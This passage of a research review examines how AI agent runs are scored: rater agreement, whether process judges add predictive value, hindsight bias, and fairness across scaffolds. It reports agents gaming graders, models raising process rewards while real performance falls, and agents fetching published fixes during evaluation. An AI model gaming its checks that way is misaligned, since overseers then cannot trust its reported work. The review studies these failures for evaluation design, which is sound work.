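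The cutoff also creates some of the disagreement in the last row. The annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average. If one annotator gives a run 0.85 and the other gives it 0.75, they nearly agree about how well the agent worked, but one passes the run and the other fails it.

### Items, categories and the step where it went wrong

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly less agreement between a model judge and human reviewers on individual criteria than on whole tasks. Each of its 133 tasks for phone agents has a list of criteria, about eight on average, such as opening the right app or sending a message with the right content. Four people reviewed 128 runs, and the model judge scored the same runs. The judge and the humans agreed on 89% of verdicts about whole tasks (kappa 0.77) and on 86% of the individual criteria (kappa 0.69).

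The smaller questions produced slightly less agreement. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to imbalanced labels, since 67% of criteria were met, but that accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 difference. The rest comes from lower raw agreement. Each person reviewed a different set of runs and was compared only with the judge, so these figures don't show how far people agree with one another. The kappa for whole tasks ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 depending on the judge, a much larger difference than splitting the verdict made.

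Raters' agreement with the judge varied less for individual criteria, where kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.72, than for whole tasks, where it ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. The rater with the lowest kappa for whole tasks had the highest for criteria. Jang and colleagues suggest that this rater agreed with the judge about what the agent had done but differed on whether a mostly completed task counted as a success.

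Agreement is much lower when raters have to explain a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected failed runs by teams of agents, in which one agent may plan the work and others carry it out. Computer science students marked the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. When two students annotated the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time (310 pairs of annotations).

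That figure isn't directly comparable to 80% agreement on a yes-or-no question, because a typical run has about 145 steps to choose from and chance agreement is close to zero. It corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4, similar to the figures for process in the web study. In 38% of all pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart, so most of the disagreements were not near misses.

The students mainly disagreed about which agent was at fault. In 205 pairs, both blamed the same agent, and in 59% of those they also picked the same step. In the other 105 pairs, they picked the same step only four times. Under the annotation rules, the planner is at fault if its instruction already contained the error, and otherwise the agent that departed from the instruction is. But applying this rule means deciding whether a vague instruction was already wrong, and that instruction may have come a hundred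 steps before the failure became visible.

This matters for recovery scores, which depend on identifying where an agent went off course. The speed version of the recovery rate is especially sensitive to disagreement about that point. If one rater thinks the trouble started 10 steps before the repair and another thinks it started 30 steps before, the same recovery gets 1/10 from the first rater and 1/30 from the second.

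*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 artificially generated runs, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has category labels for the source of the risk, how the agent misbehaved (the failure mode) and the resulting harm. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs from scratch. They matched the benchmark's labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the harm and 67.3% for the failure mode.

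Annotators agreed least on the failure mode, the label closest to a process score. It also had the most categories, 14 compared with 8 for sources and 10 for harms, and some of them are hard to tell apart. For example, if an agent repeats a tool's false result to the user without checking it, one category covers the failure to check and another covers giving inaccurate information. Annotators can choose only one, so two who fully agree about what happened can still give different labels.

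### Raters who start from a model's draft

The strongest evidence for high agreement on process comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line coding agents. For each of 1,184 failed runs, two annotators marked the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble and the point after which the agent never recovered, and they labelled the cause. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. These judgements are much harder than deciding whether a task was done, yet the annotators agreed more than Im's raters did on task correctness.

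However, both annotators started from labels and supporting evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted, then reviewed the run and decided on the final labels. If each person independently keeps the draft's label in 90% of runs, both will keep it in 81% of runs, so they will agree at least that often, whether the draft is right or wrong.

Agreement on a similar question was 40% in the study of agent teams. The students in that study also had help from a model, but it only summarised what the agents had done and did not suggest a cause. The draft may not explain the whole difference, because the coding runs were also shorter, averaging 42 steps compared with 156, and each involved a single agent, so raters did not have to decide which agent was at fault. Still, Zhao and colleagues' kappas can't show that two people would find the same error independently.

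ATBench gives a rough idea of how much an existing label can affect a rater's choice. Before releasing it, Li and colleagues had reviewers check all the labels produced by its automatic pipeline. The reviewers changed 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels. For failure modes, they changed 67 of 497 labels, or 13%. The students who labelled runs from scratch disagreed with the corrected failure-mode labels 33% of the time. Reviewers need a reason to overturn a label, so when two labels are both defensible, they tend to keep the existing one.

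The same issue affects Rosset and colleagues' main claim about their web grader, that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On outcomes, the grader's kappa with outside annotators was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but the 0.58 uses verdicts the annotators gave after reading the grader's verdict and reasons. Using the verdicts given beforehand, Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators at that stage. Their claim holds up better for process, where the grader's kappa with scores given beforehand was 0.43 and the kappas between annotators were 0.36 and 0.45.

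### What goes with agreement

| Judgment | Who is compared | What a model supplied | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness (Im) | Two raters | Nothing | 84% | 0.69 |
| Policy compliance, redefined (Im) | Two raters | Nothing | 74% | 0.31 |
| Outcome on the web (Rosset and colleagues) | Two raters | The criteria | 80% | 0.57 |
| Process on the web (Rosset and colleagues) | Two raters | The criteria | 73% | 0.45 |
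| Whole phone task (Jang and colleagues) | Raters and a judge | A draft of the criteria | 89% | 0.77 |
| One criterion of a phone task (Jang and colleagues) | Raters and a judge | A draft of the criteria | 86% | 0.69 |
| Root-cause step (Zhang and colleagues) | Two raters | A factual summary | 40% | – |
| Failure mode (Li and colleagues) | Raters and final labels | The original labels | 67% | – |
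| Labels for failed coding runs (Zhao and colleagues) | Two raters | A draft of the labels | – | 0.78–0.94 |

The studies used different tasks, raters and statistics, so comparing them can suggest what helps raters agree but can't prove it. In studies that compare success with process on the same runs, raters agree more on success. But several features of the criteria also seem to affect agreement, and both outcome and process criteria can have them.

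Raters agree more when they can point to the evidence in one place, but that isn't enough to ensure agreement. In the phone study, the judge and the humans never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but they disagreed on 15% of criteria about reporting an answer. There were only 27 criteria about tapping or selecting, so the true rate of disagreement on those could be as high as about 11%. The judge and the humans also disagreed on 11.5% of criteria about opening an app, which ought to be just as visible as tapping.

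Judging what would have happened otherwise is harder than checking a fact, such as whether a refund was issued. To find a root cause, a rater has to decide that the run would have gone differently without a certain step and that nothing later repaired the damage.

Raters also need rules for borderline cases. In Im's study, they first had to settle whether a corrected misstep was a violation. Rosset and colleagues needed similar rules for outcomes. They decided that most users would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, or a table booked through OpenTable when they had asked for Resy, but not an unrequested warranty. Someone who really did want Resy would call the booking a failure. Raters therefore agree about success partly because their instructions settle in advance what users want, and studies of users are needed to find out whether those instructions are right.

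Commitment correctness, meaning whether the agent made the right change to the database, is another outcome that can be hard to judge. Im's raters disagreed about it on a quarter of the runs, even though it seems like a factual question. In some of these runs, the customer confirmed a change but ended the conversation before the agent could make it, and the raters needed an extra rule to decide whether the agent was at fault.

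### Shared mistakes and real disagreements

Raters can agree that a run succeeded, and both be wrong, because a methodical search impressed them both. After the web annotators read the grader's reasons, they changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator had trusted the result because the agent applied the right filters and sorted by price, but a cheaper car was visible in the list.

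Some of the annotators may have deferred to the grader, since all but one of the 34 changes brought them into agreement with it. The Porsche example doesn't depend on deference, because anyone can check the screenshot for the cheaper car. It also shows a good impression of the process leading to a mistake about the outcome.

Experts can make such mistakes too. In AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of web runs, human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that those annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. The expert applied a stricter standard, so the original labels may not all be wrong, but experts still disagreed about what counts as success despite the annotators'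 high agreement with each other.

The opposite can happen as well, with raters disagreeing about something real. A failed run by a team of agents went wrong somewhere, even if two students put the error 40 steps apart. Their disagreement shows that one reader's answer isn't enough to rely on, and averaging several readings can help. The web annotators' process scores had a correlation of 0.62. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, the average of *k* such raters has a reliability of:

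*k* × 0.62 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.62)

This gives 0.77 for two raters and 0.87 for four, assuming that their errors are independent.

A benchmark that averages hundreds of runs can also tolerate considerable noise in each one. Suppose one agent keeps to the policy in 80% of runs and another in 60%, and a judge gets 15% of verdicts wrong in each direction for both agents. The measured rates will be about 71% and 57%. The errors shrink the difference from 20 points to 14, but the better agent still scores higher. Modest agreement on individual runs is therefore a serious problem when deciding whether a particular customer was mistreated, but a smaller one when comparing two agents over many runs.

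Averaging doesn't remove an error that every rater makes, though, or one that favours a particular agent. Im's judge passed all 11 forbidden changes, and its verdicts hardly varied between readings, so averaging more readings would have made little difference.

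## Prediction and intervention experiments: what a process score adds to the outcome

A process score can be useless even if two raters agree on it perfectly. An airline that uses an AI agent to handle cancellations already logs whether each one went through and what the run cost. A process score is worth collecting only if it adds to that information, for example by predicting which apparently successful cancellations will lead to complaints.

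### Why correlation with success isn't enough

In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended judging a new test by its incremental validity, which is how much it improves on predictions made from existing measures. For example, a questionnaire that predicts exam marks may be useless to a school that has last year's marks, because adding it may not make the school's predictions any more accurate.

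Correlation with success is an easier standard to meet. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested 21 models on 320 tasks in fields such as finance, travel and retail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every turn of each run from 0 to 1 on goal alignment (*g*), efficiency (*e*), use of information (*i*) and checking of results (*v*):

turn score = *g* × (0.4*e* + 0.4*i* + 0.2*v*)

A run's process score is the average of the scores for its turns. Its correlation with the task score was 0.466, and Wu and colleagues conclude that process quality is associated with success but remains an independent signal.

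The correlation of 0.466 means that task success linearly accounts for about 22% of the variation in process scores. The other 78% could reflect how the agents work, or it could reflect noise and the judge's preferences. Some of the correlation is also built into the scoring, because recovery from tool errors makes up a fifth of the task score and the model that wrote most of the scoring rubrics was given the reference solutions.

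Suppose an airline finds that success correlates 0.50 with whether the customer books again. If the process score is related to rebooking only through success, it will still correlate with rebooking at:

0.466 × 0.50 = 0.233

The process score would not improve an airline's predictions of rebooking if the airline already knew which runs had succeeded, so the 0.233 alone does not show that good process brings customers back.

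### A check that neither the agent nor the judge could see

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured incremental validity directly. Each agent got a Python project with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that failed because of the bug and would pass once the bug was fixed. The agent could run its test on the faulty code but never saw the fix. Three small open-weight models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 runs on 158 tasks from seven projects.

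A test's visible status comes from running it once on the faulty code, which any developer could do. The test either doesn't run, passes, or fails. A good test must fail at this point, but many bad ones fail too. Yan and colleagues therefore ran each test three more times, twice with the real fix and once with an unrelated patch. A test met the hidden standard if it passed both times with the fix and failed with the unrelated patch. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, only 208 met this standard.

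A judge then read each run and rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how specific the work was to the bug and how well the agent recovered from errors. In the main experiment the judge saw neither the fix nor any of the four results. Otherwise, the judge could have "predicted" the hidden results by repeating them.

Finally, a statistical model used each run's visible status, tokens, time and turns to predict whether it met the hidden standard, first without the judge's average rating and then with it. The predictions for each project came from a model fitted on the other projects. AUC measures the accuracy of these predictions. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen run that met the standard above a randomly chosen run that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

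| Judge | AUC of its score alone | Gain over status and cost | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Same, reasoning before it scores | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

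Status and cost alone reached 0.826, and adding the largest judge's scores raised this to 0.876. None of the four smaller judges clearly improved on status and cost, although their scores looked informative on their own. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason first made it better at identifying good runs, but status and cost already captured most of the information it added to its scores.

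Yan and colleagues also compared the judges directly, because two judges don't necessarily differ when one's interval excludes zero and the other's doesn't. The largest judge beat each of the other four by 0.027 to 0.036, and the intervals for all four differences exclude zero. The pattern was similar in another model family, Gemma, where the judge with 27 billion parameters added 0.049 and the two smaller ones added 0.003 or less.

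The largest judge's gain fell to 0.020 when the baseline also included eight simple counts, such as searches, test runs and files read. Yan and colleagues infer that simple counts can recover most of the judge's information, but the figures don't really support this. Adding the counts to status and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. Adding the judge's score as well raised it to 0.847, but status, cost and the score reached 0.876 without the counts. If the counts contained most of the judge's information, they should have improved the predictions by more when the judge's score was left out. The counts seem more likely to have made predictions worse on unfamiliar projects, as extra variables often do. The judge adds little to that particular model, but this doesn't show that a developer could replace the judge with counts from a log.

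### Judging the run or judging the test

The judge read the submitted test as well as the run that produced it, so its score isn't purely a process score. Its specificity rating alone had an AUC of 0.753, higher than the average of all five ratings, but anyone could assess much of specificity from the finished test. Recovery, the only one of the five ratings that isn't tied to the definition of the hidden standard, had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance.

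Three published scoring methods gave a similar pattern on the same runs. The MCP-Bench and Agent-as-a-Judge methods, whose rubrics cover what the finished test does, added 0.053 and 0.034 respectively. TRACE, which scores efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, added nothing.

So the gain may come largely from a second assessment of the product. Showing a judge the finished test without the run would settle this, but the experiment had no such condition. If that judge did equally well, the result would be an argument for better outcome graders, much like the maintainers' reviews in METR's study of patches.

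The poor result for recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The average recovery rating was 1.26 on a scale that starts at 1. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least 74% of runs got the lowest mark, and a rating that hardly varies can't separate good runs from bad ones. The runs were also limited to 14 actions, which left agents little room to make a mistake and recover.

### When the visible result says least

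The gain from the largest judge depended heavily on whose runs it was reading:

| Agent | AUC from status and cost | Gain from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.652 | 0.110 |
| 8 billion | 0.862 | 0.020 |
| 14 billion | 0.836 | 0.012 |

Only the first gain is clearly above zero. Status and cost were poor predictors for the weakest agent's tests, so the judge's score could add more. The score also had more to add among the 722 tests that ran and failed as they should, because their visible status was identical. It improved a prediction from cost by 0.103. Of the tests with process scores above the median, 42.0% met the hidden standard, against 17.2% of the rest.

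How much a process score adds therefore depends on the outcome grader it is paired with. If a developer replaces a weak outcome grader with a strong one, the same process score will probably add less.

The practical benefit also depends on what the score is used for. When Yan and colleagues simulated rejecting the least promising half of the runs, predictions that used the process score kept 97.1% of the 208 good tests, compared with 93.3% without it, a difference of about eight tests. Using the score to choose the best of several runs at the same task brought almost no benefit.

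All of this evidence comes from one kind of task. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the tests that met the hidden standard, and two others supplied none, so there is little evidence that the result carries over to new projects. The agents and judges were also small by current standards. A frontier model might be a much better judge than one with 32 billion parameters, but frontier agents might also make fewer mistakes for it to find.

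### Process counts as predictors of benchmark scores

A cheaper approach does without a judge. Running Claude Opus 4.8 through the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, costs about $10,900. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, wanted to estimate the full score from a few tasks. Their method, DualViewEval, combines the results on those tasks with six measurements from the logs:

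- the number of steps
- the share of tool calls that failed
- how evenly the agent divided its calls among reading, writing, checking and other work
- the share of calls spent on checking
- whether the agent changed anything when the task required a change
- the share of changes that it made after reading the context and then checked successfully

They tested the method on held-out agents, with and without these measurements. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the method can use 20 tasks.

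| Benchmark | Outcomes only | Process counts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4.65 | 6.92 | 4.20 |
| τ²-bench | 6.50 | 14.49 | 6.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 3.22 | 50.14 | 2.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.19 | 10.38 | 3.68 |
| APEX-Agents | 4.14 | 5.38 | 3.79 |

The counts helped on all five benchmarks, but by only 0.24 to 0.51 points. Without outcomes, they were poor predictors, and on Terminal-Bench 2 they were useless. Guo and colleagues chose the six counts from a list of twelve partly because they correlated with scores on these same benchmarks, which may make them look slightly better than they are.

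The more important limit is that the method predicts the benchmark's own success rate, which a developer who runs every task already has. Process counts can therefore substitute for outcomes that haven't been collected, but this experiment can't show that they add anything once the outcomes are known. *EarlyEval* (2026) also predicts benchmark success. It stops a run once the agent's behaviour strongly indicates success or failure, and on one benchmark the resulting ranking of 16 agents correlated 0.991 with the ranking from complete runs.

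*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a negative result from predicting which runs would succeed for a model left out of the fitting. The baseline used the model's benchmark score and some features of the task. Adding measures taken from trajectories made the predictions worse on all three accuracy metrics. With only six models, one odd model could have caused this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a pattern found in some agents will hold in others.

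### Judges who know how the run ended

A process score can look much better than it is if the judge is given the result. Yan and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter judge score the same runs again after giving it the visible status. The AUC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831, but its gain over a baseline of status and cost rose only from 0.050 to 0.056. The judge had mostly added the status to its ratings, and the baseline already included it.

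Showing the judge the real fix raised its AUC by 0.016, and hiding all tool outputs lowered it by 0.010. Neither change was clearly different from zero. The second result is slightly concerning because a judge that does as well without the tool outputs may be relying on the agent's own account of its work.

Hindsight also changes which step a judge blames. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi et al., 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files that needed changing to fix a bug. For 70 of them, a judge picked the responsible step under two conditions that differed only in whether it could see what happened after the step it was judging. When it could, it chose a later step in 59 runs, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. The average shift was 54% of the length of the run. Two other judges shifted in the same direction on a subset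 of 23 runs.

He and colleagues call this a bias, but whether it is one depends on what the judge is asked to decide. To decide if a step was sensible given what the agent knew at the time, a judge should ignore what came later, just as nobody should call a doctor's reasonable decision careless because the patient died. To find out what went wrong in a failed run, the judge needs the later steps, because an early error may have been repaired. The students who marked root causes in the study of agent teams had to read the later steps to apply their definition. Benchmark designers who report "step quality" need to state which of these two judgments they mean and show the judge only the evidence needed for it.

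*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores from a previous evaluation also shift a model judge's own scores. In the case where the experimenters tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect.

Some facts about a run aren't in the trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the trajectory and the benchmark's verdict, and asked whether the agent had gamed the grader. On a small sample of 40 trajectories, the model was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the cheats and accused 62.5% of the honest runs. The trajectory shows what an agent tried, but a judge may need the grader's source code to know whether the attempt could have affected the score. A judge with only the trajectory may therefore be unable to score constraint adherence, the process measure that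 the audits supported best.

### A bad step that changed nothing

Suppose an agent searching for a bug opens an irrelevant file at step 5. A reader would call this a mistake, and two readers would probably agree. Whether it affected the result is a separate question, which He and colleagues tried to answer by experiment. They restored a run to a chosen point, let the agent continue from there eight times, and averaged the results. If *v*ₜ is the average result after step *t*, the step's contribution is:

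contribution = *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁

Suppose the agent finds the right files in six of eight continuations from just before step 5, and in six of eight from just after it. The step's contribution is 6/8 − 6/8, or zero, even though the step was a mistake, because this agent usually recovers from it. The contribution would also be zero if the agent failed in all sixteen continuations, because the task would then be too hard for it whichever file it opened.

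The contributions of all the steps add up to the actual result minus the result expected at the start. So if an agent was almost certain to succeed and did, its steps contributed almost nothing in total, even if a judge could list a dozen defects.

He and colleagues estimated 190 such effects in 38 tasks, using 1,901 continuations. Only 5.3% reached the usual threshold for significance, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Steps may still have effects, because the estimates were imprecise. If success and failure are equally likely, an average over eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25. A step that cut the agent's chance of success by 25 percentage points could easily go undetected. Confirming that a particular step mattered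 would take many continuations, and benchmarks that label steps as decisive rarely run them.

Other features of the runs were easier to measure. The agent's next move was fairly predictable from what it had just read. When it turned to a file for the first time, that file was among the top three guesses 33% of the time if the guesses were based on the latest tool output, against 6% if they were based on the code's dependencies. The variation in results between continuations depended mainly on the task, and hardly at all on the position of the step or the tool used. He and colleagues therefore separate three levels: predicting an action, measuring the uncertainty of a task and finding the effect of a step. A method that succeeds at one level may not succeed at the others, so each needs its own evidence. A score that drops whenever an agent is working on a hard task may predict failure well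 without identifying anything the agent did wrong.

Some process scores don't need this kind of evidence. An agent that opens another customer's booking without permission has broken a rule, whether or not that affected the cancellation. But people often defend scores for efficiency, checking and recovery by claiming that these habits cause better results, and that claim does need evidence of this kind.

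### Training agents to score well

A process score that predicts well today may stop doing so once developers train agents to raise it. This is the worry about performed good process, and Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, show it happening. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to edit film trailers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. One version learned only from the quality of the finished edit. Another also learned from a judge's score for each turn, with this signal for reinforcing a turn:

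signal = outcome term + 0.5 × process term

A third version started the same way, but the weight of 0.5 fell gradually to zero between rounds 20 and 30 of the 50 training rounds. A model other than the process judge helped grade the finished edits.

| Training | Outcome score | Runs that hit a limit before finishing | Tool calls per run | Turns with a self-correction phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
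| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 | 19.0% |
| Outcome and process | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 | 24.8% |
| Same, process fading out | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 | 36.0% |

With the constant weight, the process score kept rising after about the 30th round while the outcome score fell. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. Each turn looked conscientious on its own, but in 44.1% of runs the agent used up its budget before finishing. On the task of choosing shots, it did worse than the untrained model, scoring 0.482 against 0.657.

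However, the version that faded out the process score did best overall. Most of its advantage came from the longest task, adding sound and transitions, where it scored 0.293 and the outcome-only version 0.201. Even the constant weight helped there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix good and bad turns, so a single result at the end gives the agent little information about which turns to repeat. They chose when to fade the weight after seeing the constant version go wrong, and each row describes one trained model, so the exact schedule may not work elsewhere.

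Rewarding efficiency can also backfire. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) covers agents trained to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. By the end of training, a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds had lowered success on unfamiliar machines from 83% to 75% under one reward scheme and from 87% to 79% under another. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so either drop alone could be chance. The agents given this bonus had learned to try familiar attacks before looking at the evidence. Agents penalized for time taken ended at 87% success, four points above those rewarded for success alone. Unlike the bonus, the time penalty gave agents no reason to skip looking at the evidence.

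*Better Call Reward* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model for legal questions, which wasn't an agent. As the model's training reward rose, its answers gained citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. This can also happen without retraining. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case where one model repeatedly revised its work to suit another model's evaluation, and the scores rose as the true quality declined. A developer who adjusts an agent's instructions until its process score improves runs a similar risk.

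Most of the defences researchers have proposed stop an agent from earning points by adding steps. An agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work can earn points by rerunning the same test, so *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds checks that subtract points for empty repetition and never award any. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that values a run by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its steps. If two steps score 0.9 and 0.4, adding four easy ones at 0.9 raises the sum from 1.3 to 4.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.4.

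*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition under which pursuing the process reward never keeps an agent from the best outcome. At every point in a run, the actions that earn the most process reward from then on must be among those that lead to the best outcome. The trailer editor's reward violated this condition whenever another look at the footage earned points but used up the budget it needed to finish.

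One way to stay safe is to give each situation a value φ and reward a step by the change in it:

step reward = φ(after) − φ(before)

An agent that taps the wrong button and immediately goes back loses some value and then regains it, so the total is zero. The six pointless taps that raised the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.75 in the earlier example would earn nothing. If every finished run also ends at the same φ, all runs from the same starting point earn the same total. The process reward can then speed up learning, but it can't change which run is best or teach an agent to prefer a courteous success to a rude one.

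Developers can also use a process score once, to select training examples, without using it as a reward during training. Wu and colleagues tested this in an experiment close to the one Sahoo and colleagues proposed for their lucky passes. They collected about 20,000 runs by strong models and used them to train two copies of each of three smaller models. One copy trained on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random, and the other on the 5,000 successful runs with the highest process scores. The second copy's higher pass rate is partly built in, because a pass requires a good process score from the same kind of judge. But its average task score was also higher, at 0.410 versus 0.326 for the smallest model, 0.569 versus 0.479 for the next and 0.637 versus 0.551 for the largest.

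Every run in both sets had succeeded, so the process score must have captured something useful that the success verdict missed. That may have been good working habits, but the highest-scoring runs may instead have come more often from the strongest models or from tasks that make better training material. Matching the two sets on model and task would show how much of the gain remains.

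## Comparability: whether scores mean the same across agents and benchmarks

Critics also say that process scores make agents harder to compare. How true this is depends on what is being compared. A score that is fair between two models in the same scaffold may mean little across two scaffolds, and even less across two benchmarks. The table lists the main threats to each comparison. Threats in the last column apply in addition to those in the middle one, because an unfair limit can distort both kinds of score.

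| Comparison | Threats to outcome scores | Further threats to process scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one scaffold | Limits that stop one model more often; tools that suit one model better | Reasoning that one model does out of sight; a judge that prefers one model's style |
| Two scaffolds, one model | Different budgets, retries, tools or network access | Different log contents; different meanings of "step" |
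| Two benchmarks | Different tasks, graders and environment versions | Different rubrics, judges and reference paths |

### Two models in one scaffold

Using one scaffold for every model removes many differences, but the same scaffold rule can still affect two models unequally. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. All three limit the length of a single response. When Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in Claude Code, the scaffold prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of the model's attempts at 445 tasks ended at the limit, 33 of which failed. Qwen scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. With a higher limit, it solved some of the tasks it had failed, but the gain could have been due to chance.

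Qwen would lose points for long responses on a leaderboard that ran every model in OpenCode, even though the same rule applied to every model. A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others.

Process scores are also harder to compare when some models reason privately before they act. A model that plans privately may need fewer tool calls than one that explores by trial and error, so it would score better on a count of calls even if it used more computation in total.

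### Two scaffolds around one model

Published comparisons suggest that an agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when only the scaffold changed, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 15, each attempted once.

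Liu and Han measured how much a score changes when the same model runs again in the same scaffold, which such comparisons usually leave out. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, the scaffolds' pass rates were within 1.5 points of each other, but some models had larger gaps, in both directions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

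Cost varied much more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be chance. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

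Even outcome scores are comparable only if the scaffolds have the same access and budgets. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because the agents had web access and 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published fix. They also capped steps for all three scaffolds, but the cap covered only the main conversation, so an agent that handed work to a sub-agent got extra model calls.

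*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined the reliability of rankings using about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. This share ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy without reliably showing which model is better.

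Adding tasks doesn't solve this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise no higher than:

ceiling = M / (M + I/n)

Here M is the variation from lasting differences between models, I is the variation from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

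This seems at odds with Liu and Han's finding that scaffolds hardly matter on average. But their three scaffolds are all established coding products, while the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, usually including one built for that benchmark. The estimates are also imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues analysed only success and failure, so their results suggest that even success scores, which are supposed to be comparable, may not be.

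### Twelve calls or thirty

Efficiency scores have a problem of their own, because scaffolds divide the same work into different numbers of steps. Suppose two agents fix the same bug by reading the same files, making the same edit and running the same tests. One has coarse tools, so a single call can search the project and print the matching code, and it needs 12 calls. The other has separate tools for searching, opening and scrolling, and it needs 30. The benchmark divides the length of a 10-step reference path by the number of calls:

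coarse tools: 10/12 = 0.83

fine tools: 10/30 = 0.33

If one agent completes a task in 12 coarse tool calls and another does the same work in 30 finer ones, a reference path of 10 coarse calls gives them efficiency scores of 0.83 (10/12) and 0.33 (10/30). The second agent looks much less efficient because the reference path was written for coarse tools. If each coarse call corresponds to 2.5 fine ones, as 30/12 implies, the same path takes 25 fine calls, and the second agent also scores 0.83 (25/30).

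Rewriting the reference path for each set of tools works only if someone knows how many calls with one set equal a call with another, and that ratio may vary from task to task. Counting things outside the agent, such as files read or records changed, avoids this conversion but ignores the cost of the extra calls. A scaffold normally resends the conversation so far with every call, so 30 calls may cost more than 12 even when the work is identical. A company choosing a product should count this expense, but someone comparing the models' judgment should not.

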